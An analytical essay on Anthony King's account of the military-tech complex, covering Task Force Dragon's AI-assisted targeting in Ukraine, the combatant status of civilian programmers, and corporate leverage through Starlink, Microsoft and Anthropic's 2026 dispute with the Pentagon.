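In 1961 President Dwight Eisenhower warned that the American armed forces and the arms industry might together gain unwarranted influence over government. The companies he had in mind lobbied for contracts, built bombers and missiles, and delivered the finished weapons for soldiers to use.

King thinks technology companies have a different relationship with their customer, because their employees are in the headquarters and keep revising the software during the operation. He also distinguishes these employees from the contractors who have run canteens and guarded bases since the 1990s, because the contractors' services were mostly peripheral to the fighting.

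The novelty is easy to overstate. Arms makers have long sent technicians to keep aircraft and radars working, and one of King's own Israeli examples, the Torch battle-management system, comes from Elbit, an established arms company. Goldberg cites an earlier case, the Manhattan Project, in which scientists made most of the decisions while they were developing the atomic bomb but lost their say in how to use it once it was finished and the army took over. The comparison supports King's argument, because AI software is never finished in that way and its developers keep their influence during the war itself. Eisenhower's arms makers had most of their influence beforehand, over budgets and designs.

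The companies also have customers besides the military. According to the abstract of his *Foreign Affairs* review, Freedman highlights King's history of how military contracts helped start the digital revolution and how armed forces came to rely on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir, whose global commercial interests complicate civil-military relations. Microsoft can walk away from a military customer more easily than a missile maker with one big customer can, and its staff and foreign clients may object to what an army does with its products.

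### Inside Task Force Dragon

King's main case is Task Force Dragon, the American-led group of officers and civilian programmers that supported Ukraine in 2022. It grew out of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which ran the American assistance effort that year. Much of the work was routine, such as organising logistics, but as King describes in *Digital Targeting*, the corps also used AI to help identify Russian targets, many of which then came under artillery or rocket fire.

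According to the seminar notes, the group had a chief technology officer, Jared Summers, and Palantir contractors worked alongside the staff. When the group located Gerasimov, officers ran the operation and civilians fixed the software. King argues that without the programmers, the software would soon stop being useful.

This is why he objects to "human-machine teaming". He borrows Karl Marx's idea of commodity fetishism, in which people credit a product with powers of its own and forget the labour that went into it. A team at DeepMind built the program AlphaGo and trained it on about 150,000 games, but its victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a machine defeating a man.

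The choice of phrase affects whom an army hires. An army that believes in human-machine teams will buy software and train soldiers to work with it, while one that believes in military-tech teams will also hire programmers, get them security clearances and give them desks near the commander. King's distinction may become harder to maintain if software agents start fixing the faults that civilians fixed in 2022. A headquarters might then need fewer technicians, but it would still depend on the company that supplied the agents.

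Some of the corps' biggest early difficulties were legal rather than technical. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that its work with Ukraine revealed a need for commercial data sets, but American law limited what a commander could do with data the corps had bought, and lawyers had to work out what was allowed. King found a similar problem in Liverpool, where the health service was at first unwilling to share its data with the army and the Ministry of Defence had to adjust its own permissions.

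In the passage of his *Survival* review that the publisher quotes, Gady praises King for judging military AI by an institution's "capacity to harness it effectively" rather than by the sophistication of the algorithm. An international relations scholar writing for Georgia Tech (2026) similarly argues that US forces needed decades of investment and experience before they could combine Anthropic's Claude with Palantir's Maven system for targeting in recent operations in Iran and Venezuela. According to The Cipher Brief, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* describes an officer fighting a Pentagon budget system that rewarded hardware and process over software and experimentation.

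Task Force Dragon is still a favourable case. The corps had run the Scarlet Dragon exercises since 2020, so it had two years of practice before the invasion. Its headquarters was also in Germany, so its programmers were not under fire. If sensors can find almost everything, as King expects, a headquarters full of civilian engineers would be an attractive target. His case shows that military-tech teaming can work well for a rich army helping somebody else fight, but it is less clear how well it would work for an army under attack.

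### Are the programmers combatants?

The law of war protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A contractor who keeps the servers running probably isn't taking a direct part, but one who adjusts a model so that it can find a particular general that evening plausibly is. An enemy could then lawfully attack the second contractor, who would also lack a soldier's immunity from prosecution for ordinary acts of war. Both contractors could die in a lawful strike on the headquarters, since the building itself is a military target.

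King does not settle the problem. Goldberg raises the developers' responsibility for mistakes, and also asks whether they are using military force without being soldiers and whether an army can trust them as it trusts soldiers. Javed wants more research on the developers' position.

King's concept makes these questions harder to avoid. Talk of human-machine teams leaves out the programmers, whereas he insists that they are part of the team. If so, it is hard to say that the team attacked a target but its civilian members had nothing to do with it. If a programmer changes the software overnight and it then misidentifies a family's house as a command post, the officer who orders the strike has a duty to check the target but may not know that the software was changed.

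One possible answer is to commission the technologists as reserve officers. SOFX reported that in June 2025 senior figures from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI were joining Detachment 201, a new Army Reserve unit, part-time while keeping their civilian jobs. This makes their status clearer when they are on duty. But the recruits are executives working on innovation projects, and commissioning them does not clarify the status of a contractor debugging software in a headquarters. It also creates a conflict of interest, since Palantir's chief technology officer now advises the Army, a Palantir customer, from within.

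### How much power do the companies have?

King's best-known evidence of corporate leverage is Starlink. Roy concludes from the book that AI is empowering "tech princes" such as Musk, who are becoming strategic actors. Goldberg goes further and writes that Musk cut off communications for Ukraine's whole army with a single decision.

Musk's actions were less sweeping than that. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage near Crimea in 2022 to stop a Ukrainian naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage there was already off and Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022, affecting parts of the Kherson region, though SpaceX disputed the report. The refusal over Crimea is enough to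 support King's claim, because a private businessman was deciding whether an ally of his own government could carry out an attack.

Microsoft's dispute with Israel is a weaker example. In September 2025 the company withdrew some cloud services from Unit 8200 after press reports that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Goldberg thinks this probably delayed some projects, which is much less than controlling a war. But it exposes a gap in King's favourable picture of Israel, because the conscription and shared sense of threat that tie the country's technology sector closely to the army do not bind an American company. Goldberg also wonders whether Israel's political divisions will lead some Israeli companies to refuse military work.

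The largest test came in 2026, after the book was published. Anthropic had won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and the government had accepted its restrictions on how the armed forces could use its models, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). In January 2026, a Pentagon strategy memorandum changed the department's terms for dealing with contractors. According to Semafor's *Debatable*, Anthropic wanted guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for "all lawful purposes", a phrase The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes to the Pentagon's spokesman.

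Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline and threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In response, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors. Yet the Pentagon apparently gave itself six months to stop using the company's AI, according to the host of a WBUR (2026) discussion.

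Those six months support King's argument, because a customer that could easily do without Claude would not have needed them. The rest of the episode fits his argument less well. According to Goldberg's summary, King suggests that the new complex may undermine Max Weber's definition of the state as the body with a monopoly on the use of force. But that monopoly seems fairly secure if the government can threaten to commandeer a supplier's product or cut the supplier off from much of its market.

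These cases differ mostly in how easily the customer could go elsewhere. Ukraine had no comparable satellite network and no legal power over an American company, while the Pentagon had other AI suppliers and the law on its side. Musk's influence in Ukraine is therefore a poor guide to what a company can do to the US government, though it ought to worry smaller countries that buy American software.

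King gave his interviews about the book before this dispute. In September 2025, according to a summary of his Intelligence Squared interview, he described an alliance between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon that had deepened since Google's staff protested against Maven in 2018. Anthropic's position is compatible with that, because the company was already doing military work and objected only to certain uses, including autonomous weapons. King writes in the book that the real problem is private companies' growing influence on war, not computers taking over, but in 2026 Anthropic was using its influence to try to prevent such a takeover. The Oxford comment argues that contracts are no substitute for a proper system of governance, and it does seem strange for a supplier's terms of use to settle whether a country builds autonomous weapons.

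### Will the dependence shrink?

Goldberg's main objection to premise 5 is that the arrangement may be temporary. He says operating systems once needed specialists, but after about twenty years they are stable, and armies can run and support them without real-time outside help. He expects military AI to mature in the same way. The developers would then leave, and their power to impose an embargo would shrink to that of an ordinary arms company.

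Armies show signs of trying to speed this up. The U.S. Army's *New Data Warfare Company activates as beacon of innovation* (2022) describes a unit that XVIII Airborne Corps set up in June 2022, at its commander's request, to manage and develop innovation projects in-house. This was during the support for Ukraine, when the corps had good reason to notice how much it relied on outsiders. But the corps was still bringing in industry partners to test new technology in December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of War. Three and a half years is too short to refute a prediction based on a twenty-year precedent, though the continued use of industry partners suggests that any change will come after King's 2030 horizon.

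The comparison with operating systems is also imperfect because military AI can need more urgent updates than office software. Goldberg himself agrees with King that an enemy will exploit flaws in military AI, and he notes that new AI tools appear weekly. An army can stop updating its office software for a month without much harm, but if the enemy changes its camouflage or learns to feed false data to a targeting model, somebody has to respond quickly, and the people who built the model will often be best placed to do it.

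Goldberg is probably right about the routine work. Soldiers can learn to maintain a mature targeting program, just as they learned to maintain radios. But training won't let them replace a satellite network or a company's data centres. Starlink gave Musk leverage because he controlled the satellites, not because his engineers sat in Ukrainian headquarters. So the number of civilians in headquarters could fall substantially while the companies kept most of their power.

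China would be the best test of how much of the military-tech complex comes from the technology and how much from American capitalism. King says he follows the method of Yoram Evron and Richard Bitzinger, who compared how the United States, China, Israel and India combine civilian and military technology. He kept the United States and Israel, added Britain, and left out China and India. If Chinese officers also need civilian programmers beside them, King will have found something general about how armies use AI. If the programmers are there but their employers have no say in how China fights, corporate leverage comes from who owns the technology, and a government could take that leverage away.
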